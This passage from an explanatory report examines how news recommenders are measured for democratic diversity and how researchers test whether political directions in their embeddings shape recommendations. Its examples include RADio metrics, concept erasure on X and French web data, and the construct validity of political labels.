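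Few archives have tags for public value or for whose voice is heard, and tagging everything would take too long. Meese and Herbertson propose clustering a month of articles from the Australian site News.com.au, sampling every cluster and asking a nationally representative panel to rate the sample. A model would then predict ratings for other articles. Their clusters are based on features of the headlines, such as the prominence of the people named, but the same sampling would work with clusters based on reading behaviour. They had not yet run the survey when they published the plan.

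### From democratic aims to distances

Once the articles have tags, the newsroom can measure what the recommender does with each category. To judge the result, it also has to decide what the recommender is for. Natali Helberger, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, describes four models of democracy that lead to different answers:

- Under the liberal model, people know best what they need, so recommendations should follow their preferences.
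- The participatory model puts the common good first. Everyone should learn about important events, in a form that suits them.
- The deliberative model aims for reasoned debate, with different viewpoints presented equally and calmly.
- Under the critical model, news should challenge the status quo and give space to people who otherwise go unheard.

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five metrics based on these models. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, rewrote them all as distances between two distributions. P holds the shares of each category in a reference set, such as all available articles, and Q holds the shares in the recommendations. If M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

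½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all the categories. RADio uses the square root of this number. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

The table gives the comparison behind each metric and the result each model calls for. A dash means the model makes no demand.

| Metric | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
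|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics recommended and topics the user has read | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of recommended articles and of those the user has read | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events recommended to two different users | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in recommended and available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
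| Representation | Viewpoints or parties in recommended and available articles | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority voices in recommended and available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

For representation, the models differ in the share of space they aim to give each viewpoint. "Reflective" means in proportion to how often the viewpoint appears, "equal" means the same share for each, and "inverse" means the most space for the rarest. A recommender can therefore meet its aim even when its mix of viewpoints is far from that of the available articles. *D-RDW* (2025), a recommender built for deliberative aims and tested on Ekstra Bladet's data, was among the systems that departed most from the available mix of parties.

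The last row has a serious problem because a critical newsroom wants a high score for alternative voices, but the score measures only the size of a difference, not its direction. If 20% of the people in the available articles belong to minorities, a list with no minority voices scores higher than a list with 30%. The same problem affects activation, where a very calm list and a very emotional one can score the same. Anyone who reports these two metrics should give the shares next to the score.

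The tags used to calculate the scores can be crude too. In a test on Microsoft News data, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page, a rule they acknowledge is "largely oversimplified".

### A worked example

Suppose the available articles are 40% politics, 30% sport and 30% culture, as in the cluster table, while the recommendations are 70% politics, 20% sport and 10% culture. Averaging the two shares for each category gives 55% politics, 25% sport and 20% culture.

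| | Available (P) | Recommended (Q) | Average (M) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.030 |
| Sport | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Culture | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| Total | | | | 0.075 |

The divergence is about 0.075 bits, so the score on RADio's scale is √0.075, or about 0.27. Culture contributes the most to the divergence because it lost two thirds of its share, even though the share of politics changed by more percentage points.

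An editor can conclude from the shares that the recommender shows more politics, and less sport and culture, than the site offers. The score of 0.27 alone is not enough to conclude this, because it would be the same if the site offered 70% politics and the recommender showed 40%, with the other shares swapped too. The score is more useful for comparing two recommenders on the same articles and categories, or for noticing that something has changed since last month.

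The editor cannot conclude from the score that the mix is bad, because the extra politics might suit a participatory newsroom in an election week. The score also doesn't show whether the political articles favour one side, or whether the extra politics comes from the model or from readers' past clicks.

The order of the articles can affect the score more than the mix. RADio usually gives the article in position r a weight of 1/r, because people are less likely to look further down a list. For example, ten recommendations might include seven articles on politics, two on sport and one on culture. If culture comes first, then sport, then politics, the score is only about 0.04. If the order is reversed, it is about 0.45. An editor can fairly compare two scores only if both use this weighting or neither does. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) omits it when scoring a pool of candidate articles,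 whose order readers never see.

Short lists also raise the score. Suppose a site is half politics and half sport, and each user gets one article chosen at random. Each list covers only one subject and so scores 0.56, even though the lists together match the site. This may help explain a surprising result in the Microsoft News test, where random selection had the highest score on every metric, including distance from the pool it was drawn from. On topic calibration, random selection scored 0.66 and four trained recommenders scored between 0.57 and 0.58, which looks high without that baseline for comparison.

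One day's data is not enough either. In the same test, the trained recommender LSTUR gave sport 13% of its top five places over six days and 27.5% on a later day, although sport's share of the candidates had risen only from 12% to 16%.

### Using the measures in newsrooms

Ekstra Bladet had a practical reason to look beyond accuracy. The best systems in a 2024 competition on its data predicted clicks about equally well, but news made up 42% of one system's recommendations and 4% of another's, according to Vrijenhoek. An earlier study of the newspaper's recommender during the 2022 Danish election found that people with personalised recommendations read more soft news, such as celebrity stories, and saw slightly more coverage of right-wing parties than people who saw the editors' selection.

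To find out what the newspaper's staff wanted to measure, Vrijenhoek and three colleagues held four two-hour workshops there, each with seven to ten editors, engineers and other employees. They wanted each block of recommendations to have roughly the same mix of topics as the whole site, which fits RADio well. They also wanted to measure surprise, niche interests and newsworthiness. But one participant said it was not the newspaper's job to give every party equal time, which is what a dashboard built around the deliberative model would have measured.

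When the researchers returned with working versions, some of the definitions no longer worked. The participants had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but now thought it depended on which topics mattered at the time. For example, drones had been a niche subject until people saw Russian drones over Copenhagen, and then any story about them was breaking news. A list of important topics would solve this if someone kept it up to date, but the participants said nobody at Ekstra Bladet would.

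Participants mostly read the charts correctly but were not confident that they had. One editor asked what they could do if a recommender scored badly, which matters because a newsroom has little use for a score it cannot act on.

One method, from Kruse and colleagues, multiplies each article's predicted chance of a click by the ratio of its category's target share to the share the model currently gives that category, then rescales the results. In the worked example, where the target is the available mix, the multipliers are 0.57 for politics, 1.5 for sport and 3 for culture. Before rescaling, a political article with a 10% chance drops to 5.7% and a culture article with a 4% chance rises to 12%, so the culture article now ranks higher.

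On Ekstra Bladet's data, the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available. Moving recommendations towards this mix improved prediction accuracy slightly, while giving every category an equal share generally reduced it. But the method moved users' lists only a little towards the target. The average distance between a user's top ten and the target, on a scale with no upper limit, fell from 3.80 to 3.42 at best, while an older method that builds each list to fit the target reached 0.50. The newer method leaves more room for personal taste, so the choice depends on whether the newsroom wants the right mix for every reader or only across the site.

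Some editorial judgements cannot be expressed as category shares. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with news recommendation engineers, one participant recalled a recommender linking a report of arson at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. A system that compares content would probably rate the two articles a good match. Newsrooms handle such cases with explicit rules, and some interviewees saw dashboards as a way to monitor them. Dashboards may also lead journalists to game the metrics for short-term gains, and *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a case study of news recommendation at an established publisher, recommends regular monitoring to prevent this.

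### Constructing Political Coordinates

RADio ignores the order of categories. If someone has read only far-right articles, a list of moderately right-wing ones and a list of far-left ones both score 1. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that accounts for the order. It also builds a space for news recommendation in which every coordinate has a name.

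The method first separates an article's political slant from the rest of its content. A language model turns the title and description into numbers, and a second network turns those into two lists of 128 numbers each. A classifier then predicts from each list whether the article's outlet is on the left, in the centre or on the right. The second network is trained to make this prediction easy from the first list and impossible from the second. A user's position is the average of the first lists for the articles they have read, weighted towards those they were more likely to choose.

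This space still has 128 unnamed dimensions. To make it readable, the researchers added nine landmarks. Each landmark is the average member of a group from a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, such as "solid liberals", "core conservatives" or the politically disengaged "bystanders". A user's new coordinates are their distances from the nine landmarks. An editor can understand "close to core conservatives, far from solid liberals" without knowing anything about the 128 dimensions.

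These coordinates can still shift when engineers retrain the model, because retraining can rotate the space. Before measuring distances, the researchers divide each dimension by the range the landmarks cover on it, and rotation changes those ranges.

The recommender finds the eight users whose pattern of distances differs most from a given user's, adds people similar to those eight, and suggests articles this group liked. The aim is to show people other views on topics they already read about.

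The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated users, each with a history of 20 articles. Every article had its outlet's AllSides rating, from −2 (left) to +2 (right). They measured how far recommendations moved from a user's past reading using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points articles must shift along the scale to turn one set into the other. If a user's history on immigration is all at +1 and the recommendations are half at 0 and half at −1, the distance is 1.5. The researchers considered a distance of 1.5 to 2 ideal.

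| | Similar users | Opposite users, by ratings | Opposite users, by political coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.64 | – | 0.41 |
| Distance from past reading on the same topic | 1.00 | – | 1.64 |
| Variety of slants, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average slant, ignoring its side | 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The method did what its designers intended, including lowering the click rate. For core conservatives, the average slant of the recommendations was 1.39 with the ordinary method and −0.38 with the new one. The political coordinates also avoided a failure of the simpler approach, which finds opposite users from their ratings alone. On technology, that approach gave core conservatives 107 recommendations, all from outlets at −2. With the coordinates, the average slant was −0.91 and the articles were more varied.

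However, the table lacks a random baseline, which matters because the article pool had equal numbers of articles at all five scores. Ten articles picked at random from such a pool would have a variety of about 0.85, higher than the method's 0.70. If each topic were evenly spread too, random picks would average 2.0 points away from a history entirely at +2 and 1.4 points from one entirely at +1, a range that includes the method's 1.64. The method clearly beats a recommender that follows similar users, but the results do not show that it finds opposing views better than random selection would.

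The simulation also makes the landmarks look better than they might be in practice, because the researchers generated the users from the same nine Pew groups that supplied the landmarks. Real people may fit none of these groups. The slant scores are based on outlets rather than individual articles, so the Telegraph's report on Farage would count as conservative regardless of its content. A newsroom could test the method by placing readers who have volunteered their political views, checking whether the nearest landmark describes them, and then comparing the recommendations with random picks on the same topics.

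## Testing whether a labelled direction changes the recommendations

A direction in a recommender's representation can order users from left-wing to right-wing without affecting what they see. To test for an effect, researchers remove or weaken the direction, recompute the recommendations and compare them with the originals.

### Encoded but not used

In a model that ranks by inner product, a direction w of length 1 contributes

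(u · w)(v · w)

to the score, which is the user's position along the direction times the item's. If all the candidate items have the same position along w, this adds the same amount to all of a user's scores and leaves their order alone.

In the following example, the second coordinate identifies each user's politics perfectly.

| | Item C (0.8, 0.3) | Item D (0.4, 0.3) | Item D moved to (0.4, −0.3) |
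|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing user (0.5, −1) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Right-wing user (0.5, 1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

With D in its original place, both users get C first, and deleting the second coordinate would not change that. Once D moves, the left-wing user gets D first, while the right-wing user still gets C. The users' positions are the same in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at users could not tell the cases apart. Even when the direction affects these scores, a later ranking stage may ignore or reverse the effect.

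Language model researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. A simple classifier could identify from BERT's representation whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. After that information was removed, BERT still predicted 94.2% of words correctly, compared with 94.0% before. But removing the part of speech, which the classifier identified with 92% accuracy, reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across six properties, how easily a classifier could identify a property had almost no correlation with how much accuracy BERT lost when it was removed.

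### Removing the direction from the X reconstruction

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied the same idea to their reconstruction of X's embedding. They took the direction that best matched Left-Right positions and projected it out, replacing each account's position x with

x − (x · w)w.

Removing the direction w flattens the space along it and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The researchers then searched for the best remaining Left-Right direction, removed that too, and repeated this until the best match was no longer statistically significant at the 1% level.

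The repetition is necessary because positions along perpendicular directions can still be correlated. In the earlier example of four people, the first coordinate minus the second matched their Left-Right scores perfectly. Projecting that direction out moves A to (1, 1), B to (1.5, 1.5), and both C and D to (3, 3). These new positions still have a correlation of 0.38 with the scores.

Ramaciotti's 2024 report gives a larger example, with 1,000 simulated people who have three independent traits, one of them political. Before the projection, a regression on the learned space estimated the political trait with an average error of 0.08. Afterwards, the error was 0.69. But guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 0.80, so a single projection did not remove all the political information, even in very favourable conditions.

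In the X study, the stopping rule allowed a remaining correlation of up to 0.194, hardly more than random labels would produce with 256 weights. The researchers then computed 50 recommendations for every account from the original space and 50 from the altered one.

The suggestions became more politically diverse, measured as the standard deviation of the suggested accounts' Left-Right positions. The increase was moderate (Cohen's d = 0.477), meaning that the average rose by 0.477 times the typical variation between users. If both sets of values followed bell curves, a randomly chosen list from the altered space would be more diverse than one from the original space about 63% of the time. The main text does not give the increase in points on the Left-Right scale or explain how the measure treats the 69% of accounts without a Left-Right position.

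To check relevance, the researchers compared what the two sets of suggested accounts posted about, using 19 broad topics. The average cosine similarity was 0.948, with an interval from 0.751 to 0.999. A score this high can still hide a sizeable difference in topics. If one set's posts were 60% news, 20% sport and 20% culture, and the other's were 45%, 35% and 20%, their similarity would also be 0.948, even though the second set had a quarter less news. A comparison with 50 random accounts would show how much of the 0.948 comes from most accounts posting about news. The measure also misses differences that many users care about, such as the difference between a socialist and a nationalist who both post about pensions.

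On real suggestions that the researchers had held back, the altered space was 20.6% less informative about whether X had made a given suggestion. This result is less prominent than the diversity result but more useful, because it connects the removed directions to what X showed people. The diversity result compares two simulated lists, so it shows only that the reconstruction uses those directions. The 20.6% drop is also in tension with the paper's conclusion, based on the topic measures, that removal affects relevance only marginally.

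### Is it politics or just damage?

Removing any information from a model may make it worse, so a drop in performance is not enough to show that the model used political information. Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this lowers performance as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the property. The second gives the removed label back to the model and retrains the later stages. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop.

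The random control matters most for repeated projection, the approach the X study adapted. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with three removal methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after they removed information about each word's grammatical role. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

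| Method | Directions removed | Grammatical role removed | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Repeated projection nearly destroyed BERT's performance, but random removal did even more damage, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used grammar. The other two methods caused a smaller loss that was clearly due to grammar. Repeated projection failed the comparison with random removal for two of the three properties tested.

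The X study probably removed far fewer directions than this test, because it had one scale to remove rather than 41 grammatical labels. The main text does not give the number, which could be a handful or several dozen out of 256. It does report a partial control, in which removing Left-Right position changed the set of suggested accounts more than removing any other trait the researchers tried. But if Left-Right position also took more rounds to remove, part of that difference could be damage from the extra rounds. The 20.6% is suggestive but not conclusive until someone compares it with the loss from removing random directions.

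Mean projection avoids the repetition by removing the direction between the groups' average positions. For a numerical scale, the equivalent direction weights each coordinate by its covariance with the score. In the four-person example, this direction is (10, −1), and removing it brings the remaining correlation to zero in one step. The direction that best predicts a trait is therefore not necessarily the best one to remove. LEACE also needs only one step, and is designed to change the positions as little as possible.

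### Weakening two dimensions in a trained model

Faverjon and colleagues had an easier task because they owned the model and had already found two political dimensions among its twelve, L3 for the right and L4 for the left. They multiplied every user's and every website's values on both dimensions by (1 − α) and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Because the factor applies to both sides of the inner product, the political part of each score is multiplied by (1 − α)², which leaves a quarter of it at α = 0.5.

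For example, a left-wing user has 0.8 on the left-wing dimension and 0.5 on a general one. On the same two dimensions, a left-wing site is at (0.9, 0.2) and a mainstream site is at (0.1, 0.9).

| α | Score of left-wing site | Score of mainstream site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The mainstream site overtakes the left-wing one just above α = 0.25, so a user could notice a change well before the dimension is gone. Trying many values of α, as the researchers did, shows whether recommendations change gradually or all at once.

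In the real data, every group's recommendations moved gradually from sites on its own side towards the centre and became less diverse. The researchers' explanation is that people share a mixture of partisan and mainstream sites, so when the model can no longer use L3 and L4, the partisan sites drop out and the mainstream ones remain. The share of recommended outlets classed as "Hyper-center", the most cited and traditional French media, grew as α rose, which supports this explanation.

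### Is the loss of accuracy "marginal"?

The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. They measured accuracy with Hits@10, the share of the top ten suggestions that were correct, which was 0.35 for the full model. The drop ranged from 0.02 for right-wing users, or one fewer correct suggestion in every fifty shown, to 0.11 for far-left users, or about one fewer in every ten.

Measured against the overall 0.35, those losses are 31% and 6%. The fairer comparison is with each group's own starting accuracy, which the paper gives only in a chart. The relative loss for the far left depends on that baseline:

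| Far-left baseline | After a fall of 0.11 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 44% |
| 0.35 | 0.24 | 31% |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 1.00 | 0.89 | 11% |

Hits@10 cannot exceed 1, so recommendations for the far left lost at least 11% of their accuracy whatever the baseline, and probably much more. "Marginal" reasonably describes the loss for the right, but not for the far left. A platform that removed these dimensions and reported only the average loss would hide the much larger loss for one political group.

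The study's main text does not compare this loss with the effect of removing other dimensions. L3 and L4 are a sixth of the model, and removing any two dimensions might cause a similar loss. There are only 66 possible pairs, so the researchers could test them all. They could also test weakening L1, which *How algorithms recommend political content on social networks*, a slide presentation by Faverjon and Ramaciotti Morales, links to business and IT professionals. If weakening L1 caused as large a loss for far-left users as weakening L4, the loss would be weak evidence that the model uses L4 politically. The movement of recommendations towards the centre is better evidence that the model uses L3 and L4 politically, because there is no obvious reason for random damage to push left-wing and right-wing users' recommendations in opposite directions.

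### Why diversity rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies' opposite results are more likely due to what was recommended, accounts in one and websites in the other, than to how diversity was measured. Both used the standard deviation of Left-Right positions. Faverjon and colleagues also divided it by the standard deviation across all available sites, but dividing by a constant cannot turn a rise into a fall.

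An account's position is that of one person or organisation, while a site's position is the average for the people who share it. If people at 2 and people at 8 share a newspaper equally, it gets a 5, the same as a newspaper that only centrists share. Widely shared sites therefore tend to be near the middle. The invented lists below show how a left-wing user's recommendations can change when a recommender stops using politics.

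| | Positions before | Positions after | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Rises from 0.71 to 2.24 |
| Websites | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 4.5, 5, 5, 5.5 | Falls from 1.50 to 0.35 |

In both rows, the average moves from the left to the centre. The accounts become more varied because the pool includes popular people on all sides, while the websites become less varied because the popular ones have similar average positions.

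The real pools differed in this way too. Many of the accounts in the X study were well known and involved in French politics. Faverjon and colleagues had far more websites to choose from, but a small number of mainstream outlets could fill a top ten. A list of 50 also leaves more room for variety than a list of 10. The interventions were not equally thorough either. The X study removed directions until no significant correlation remained, while Faverjon and colleagues left ten dimensions untouched, some of which may also carry political information.

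Faverjon and Ramaciotti Morales acknowledge in their slides that the effect depends on which items are at the top and on existing "filter bubbles". Researchers could test the explanation by using the trained model to recommend users as well as websites, before and after weakening the same two dimensions. If diversity rose for users and fell for websites, the difference would be due to the type of item.

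Neither result means that removing politics is good or bad for diversity in general. As Ramaciotti argues, the purpose of removing it is to stop the recommender from using a trait, which is different from aiming for a particular mix. A regulator who wants people to see more viewpoints should measure that directly.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Both interventions remove information that a weighted sum of coordinates can capture. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that more flexible classifiers can still recover a trait after the standard linear methods have removed it. It is possible to remove more, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows how usefulness declines as protection against such classifiers increases.

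A recommender that ranks accounts by inner products can still use politics after all linear information about politics has been removed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti accept that their method removes only linear information, but argue that this is enough because inner products are linear too. Suppose two left-wing accounts are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two right-wing accounts are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both sides have an average position of (0, 0), so no direction correlates with politics and the method has nothing to remove. But for a user at (1, 0), the recommender gives the left-wing account at the same position a score of 1, both right-wing accounts 0 and the other left-wing account −1. Users at the other three positions also get an account from their own side as their top suggestion.

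The argument is correct about a user's average score across all accounts, but people see only the top of the list. Real spaces could easily have this shape if each side contains several distinct communities. The rise in diversity shows that the X intervention had some effect, but not that the recommendations stopped depending on politics.

Even the linear part of the check can mislead if it uses the same data as the removal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of removing sensitive traits from image representations, points out that LEACE guarantees a linear classifier will fail on the data used for the removal. That failure doesn't show that a classifier would also fail on new data. An analyst should therefore fit the removal on some labelled accounts and test for remaining political information in others.

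Correlated traits cause a different problem. Suppose 80% of left-wing users and 20% of right-wing users care about ecology, and the representation records this interest as 1 or 0, so the two groups average 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.6 from every left-wing user makes the averages equal, and the representation passes a linear test. But ecology fans are now at 0.4 if they are left-wing and at 1 if they are right-wing, so anyone who knows that a user likes ecology can work out their politics from the representation. The alternative is to delete the interest in ecology and recommend worse content to everyone who has it.

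He and colleagues prove that this conflict holds for linear methods in general when a trait and a useful signal are associated and each has two values. They also found it in chest X-rays. After they removed information about whether a patient had a chest tube, they could still detect that information among patients with the same diagnosis. The equivalent check for a recommender is to test whether politics can still be detected within each group of users who share the same interests. In the X study, this check matters most for popularity, because it correlates with the Left-Right direction. If the altered space led to recommendations of more famous or less famous accounts, that alone could have changed the diversity of the lists.

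Neither team changed what anyone saw on a platform. The X simulation also leaves out X's later rules, some of which are meant to vary the suggestions. On a live platform, users would react to new suggestions, and the model would next be retrained on those reactions. It could relearn the political direction within one retraining cycle, since people would keep following and sharing along political lines.

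### The minimum evidence to ask for

Before accepting that a recommender uses political leaning, a regulator or journalist should ask for at least the following:

1. The direction predicts the politics of users or items that the analyst did not use to find it.
2. Removing it changes the top of the list, where users will see the difference, and not only the underlying scores.
3. The change is clearly larger than the change from removing the same number of random directions, repeated many times. Neither study reports this comparison in its main text, and it needs no new data.
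4. The change is political. Left-wing and right-wing users should lose suggestions from their own side, and the effect should remain among users with similar interests and for accounts of similar popularity.
5. The altered model is worse at predicting real recommendations, if the model is a reconstruction of somebody else's system. The 20.6% loss in the X study is evidence of this kind, though it still needs the random comparison.

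A swap test would strengthen the case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, contrasts removal with activation patching, which copies part of one internal representation into another. Removal tests whether a model needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. In a recommender, the analyst would give a left-wing user a right-wing user's position along the political direction and leave everything else unchanged. If the recommendations moved to the right, and moved back when the analyst reversed the swap, damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation for the change.

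Showing that a platform currently uses political leaning requires running the same tests on its current model, with all later ranking rules switched on. Only the platform, or someone with access to its systems, can run them. If the platform claims to have stopped using political leaning, it should also show that a non-linear classifier cannot recover users' politics from the altered representation. It should also report the loss of accuracy for each political group alongside that group's baseline.

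## What political and editorial labels leave out

A direction can change what a recommender shows and still have the wrong label. Suppose an analyst weakens a direction labelled "right-wing" and right-wing accounts disappear from people's suggestions. Much the same could happen if the direction separated people who post about religion from people who don't, and those who do were often right-wing.

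### Does a label measure what its name suggests?

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies the social sciences' tests for this problem to computer systems. It distinguishes a construct, the idea someone wants to measure, from the calculation used to measure it. Political ideology is a construct because nobody can observe it directly.

One example is software that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest needs, but it predicted costs instead. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so cost was a poor measure of need even if the software predicted costs well. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

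Construct validity is the extent to which a calculation measures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and stress that it is always a matter of degree.

| Aspect | Question for a "right-wing" label |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the accounts with the highest scores look right-wing to people who know the country? |
| Content | Has the analyst explained what "right-wing" means, and does the calculation cover all of it? |
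| Convergent | Do the scores agree with a trusted measure of the same thing? |
| Discriminant | Do they agree too closely with something else, such as age or religion? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the calculation left out, such as votes? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers already know about the right? |
| Consequential | What happens to people and publishers when someone uses the label? |

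Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, is easy to overestimate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two tools for predicting reoffending may agree only because both count arrests instead of crimes. Ameen and Healey's test has a similar problem because they used AllSides' ratings both to label their clusters and to test the resulting scores. They describe the ratings as independent evidence, but a wrong rating for an outlet would affect both the scores and the ratings used to check them. Asking people to judge posts with the links removed would be a more independent test.

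The gender scale in the X study is an example of weak content validity. The software that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used gives each user a probability of being male. A user at 0.95 is more likely to be male than a user at 0.7, not more male, so a direction that matches this scale could partly reflect how clearly people's profiles indicate their gender.

### Several kinds of politics on one scale

Peralta and colleagues sorted about 230,000 French Twitter users into four groups by who followed whom. One group, γ, is near the centre on the left-right scale and mostly follows centrist politicians, but is markedly hostile to elites. A newsroom with only a left-right scale would call both these users and people content with the political establishment "centrist". Party names would not help much either, because γ does not match any of the groups the researchers found among MPs.

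Readers should be wary of the word "centrist" when an analyst gives it to everyone with a middling score. The analyst can add a second scale and check whether it splits the group. But another scale helps only if it measures something different. In other French data, hostility to elites and opposition to the EU were almost the same scale.

A scale can also fail to apply in another country. AllSides's definition of a "Left" outlet includes the belief that all humans have a right to healthcare, which many European conservatives share. The Guardian, a British newspaper, was among the outlets that Bluesky users cited most, and Ameen and Healey gave it −2 based on these American ratings. That score is reasonable for a study of an American election, but it does not show how far left the paper is in British politics. Ameen and Healey acknowledge that their method assumes a two-party system and that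 other countries would need their own ratings. Readers of a report that applies American ratings to German feeds should ask for a test with German raters before accepting its labels.

### Following is not agreeing

People follow some accounts because the platform suggested them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a report that X's "Who to follow" suggestions lead to more than an eighth of all follows. A political label based on follows therefore partly reflects X's earlier suggestions.

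In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists without detectably changing their party loyalties. An analyst who inferred party support from those follows could have been wrong.

The γ group may be another case. Centrists were in government in France at the time, and some people hostile to elites may have followed them to monitor what they did.

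A common sign of this mistake is calling people "conservatives" when the analyst has seen only their follows, shares or comments. "People who mostly follow right-wing MPs" is longer but accurate. The analyst can then ask a sample of them about their politics. If 80% describe themselves as right-wing, "a mostly right-wing audience" fairly describes the group, but calling each member right-wing would be wrong for one in five. For traits such as race and gender, Jacobs and Wallach prefer people's own answers, and they warn that even careful inference can do harm.

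### Averages and the variation they hide

Peralta and colleagues put some French MPs in a group called "Others", which includes parties from across the political spectrum, so the group's average left-right position would describe few of its members.

The problem is harder to notice when the average is not near zero. In this invented example, both clusters have an average outlet rating of −0.6, so both count as left-leaning under Ameen and Healey's cut-off of −0.5.

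| | Links in the cluster | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 60 rated −1, 40 rated 0 | −0.6 | 0.49 |
| Cluster 2 | 65 rated −2, 35 rated +2 | −0.6 | 1.91 |

More than a third of the links in Cluster 2 go to outlets at the far right end of the scale. If a newsroom reduced the reach of "left-leaning" clusters to balance its feed, it would also reduce the reach of these links.

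A large spread in a cluster's ratings, or no published spread, is a warning sign. An analyst who finds a large spread can split the cluster and label the parts separately if each part still has enough rated links. Otherwise, "mixed" is a better label than "left-leaning".

### Labels after retraining

Retraining can rotate a model's coordinates and leave a label attached to the wrong coordinate. There seems to be no published case of this happening to a political label on a live platform. Outsiders rarely see two versions of the same model, so they would have little chance of detecting such a case.

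Jacobs and Wallach give an example of an unreliable measure from education. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a test of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A person's teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year. Researchers can check for this problem by assessing test-retest reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured has not changed.

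A changed score can also be correct, just as two accurate measurements of a person's height can differ because people get shorter as they age. To check whether the label is unreliable or people's behaviour has changed, an analyst can first retrain the model on the old data. If the political order of accounts changes a lot, the label is unreliable. If it changes only after retraining on new data, people's behaviour has probably changed.

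A label such as "dimension 17 is nationalism", with no model version, will probably be inaccurate after the model is retrained. Even a label tied to known accounts should not be used after the model changes until someone has repeated the test.

### Similarity scores that depend on training

Analysts often defend a cluster label by pointing to its members' high cosine similarity. But the stretch described earlier can change that similarity without changing any recommendation. Steck and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a model has as many dimensions as items. One permitted stretch makes the similarity between every pair of different items exactly zero, so an analyst would find no clusters. Another gives the same items quite different similarities.

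*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training causes the problem. Bouhsine argues that no stretch is possible if engineers force every item's list of numbers to have length 1 during training, but accepts that the problem is real for ordinary inner-product recommenders and that rescaling the lists afterwards does not solve it.

The proof has a gap, because changes in different dimensions can cancel out. Items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second coordinates by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). They still have length 1, but their similarity is now 0.5. Dividing the users' coordinates by the same amounts keeps every score the same. This is very unlikely with thousands of items pointing in many directions, so Bouhsine's remedy should work in practice.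 But a unique similarity may still not be meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution is the best.

Outsiders cannot retrain a platform's model, but if they can obtain its scores, they can use another remedy from Steck and colleagues and compare the model's predictions instead of its positions. If we add a second user at (0.2, 0.9) to the two-dimensional example at the start, the two users' scores are 0.78 and 0.36 for item A, and 0.35 and 0.83 for item B. The cosine similarity between these two lists is 0.74. The stretch does not change the scores, so it cannot change this similarity. The similarity depends on which users the analyst includes, so they should be a fair sample.

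A bare claim such as "these groups are 0.8 similar", with no word on training, is a warning sign.

### Features with no everyday name

The main text of the X study gives correlations for six traits in a 256-dimensional space. The researchers could look only for traits they had data on. A newspaper's recommender might learn, for example, that the same people read about restaurant closures, school timetables and roadworks. No section of the newspaper covers all three, so a report could easily omit this pattern even if it strongly affected recommendations.

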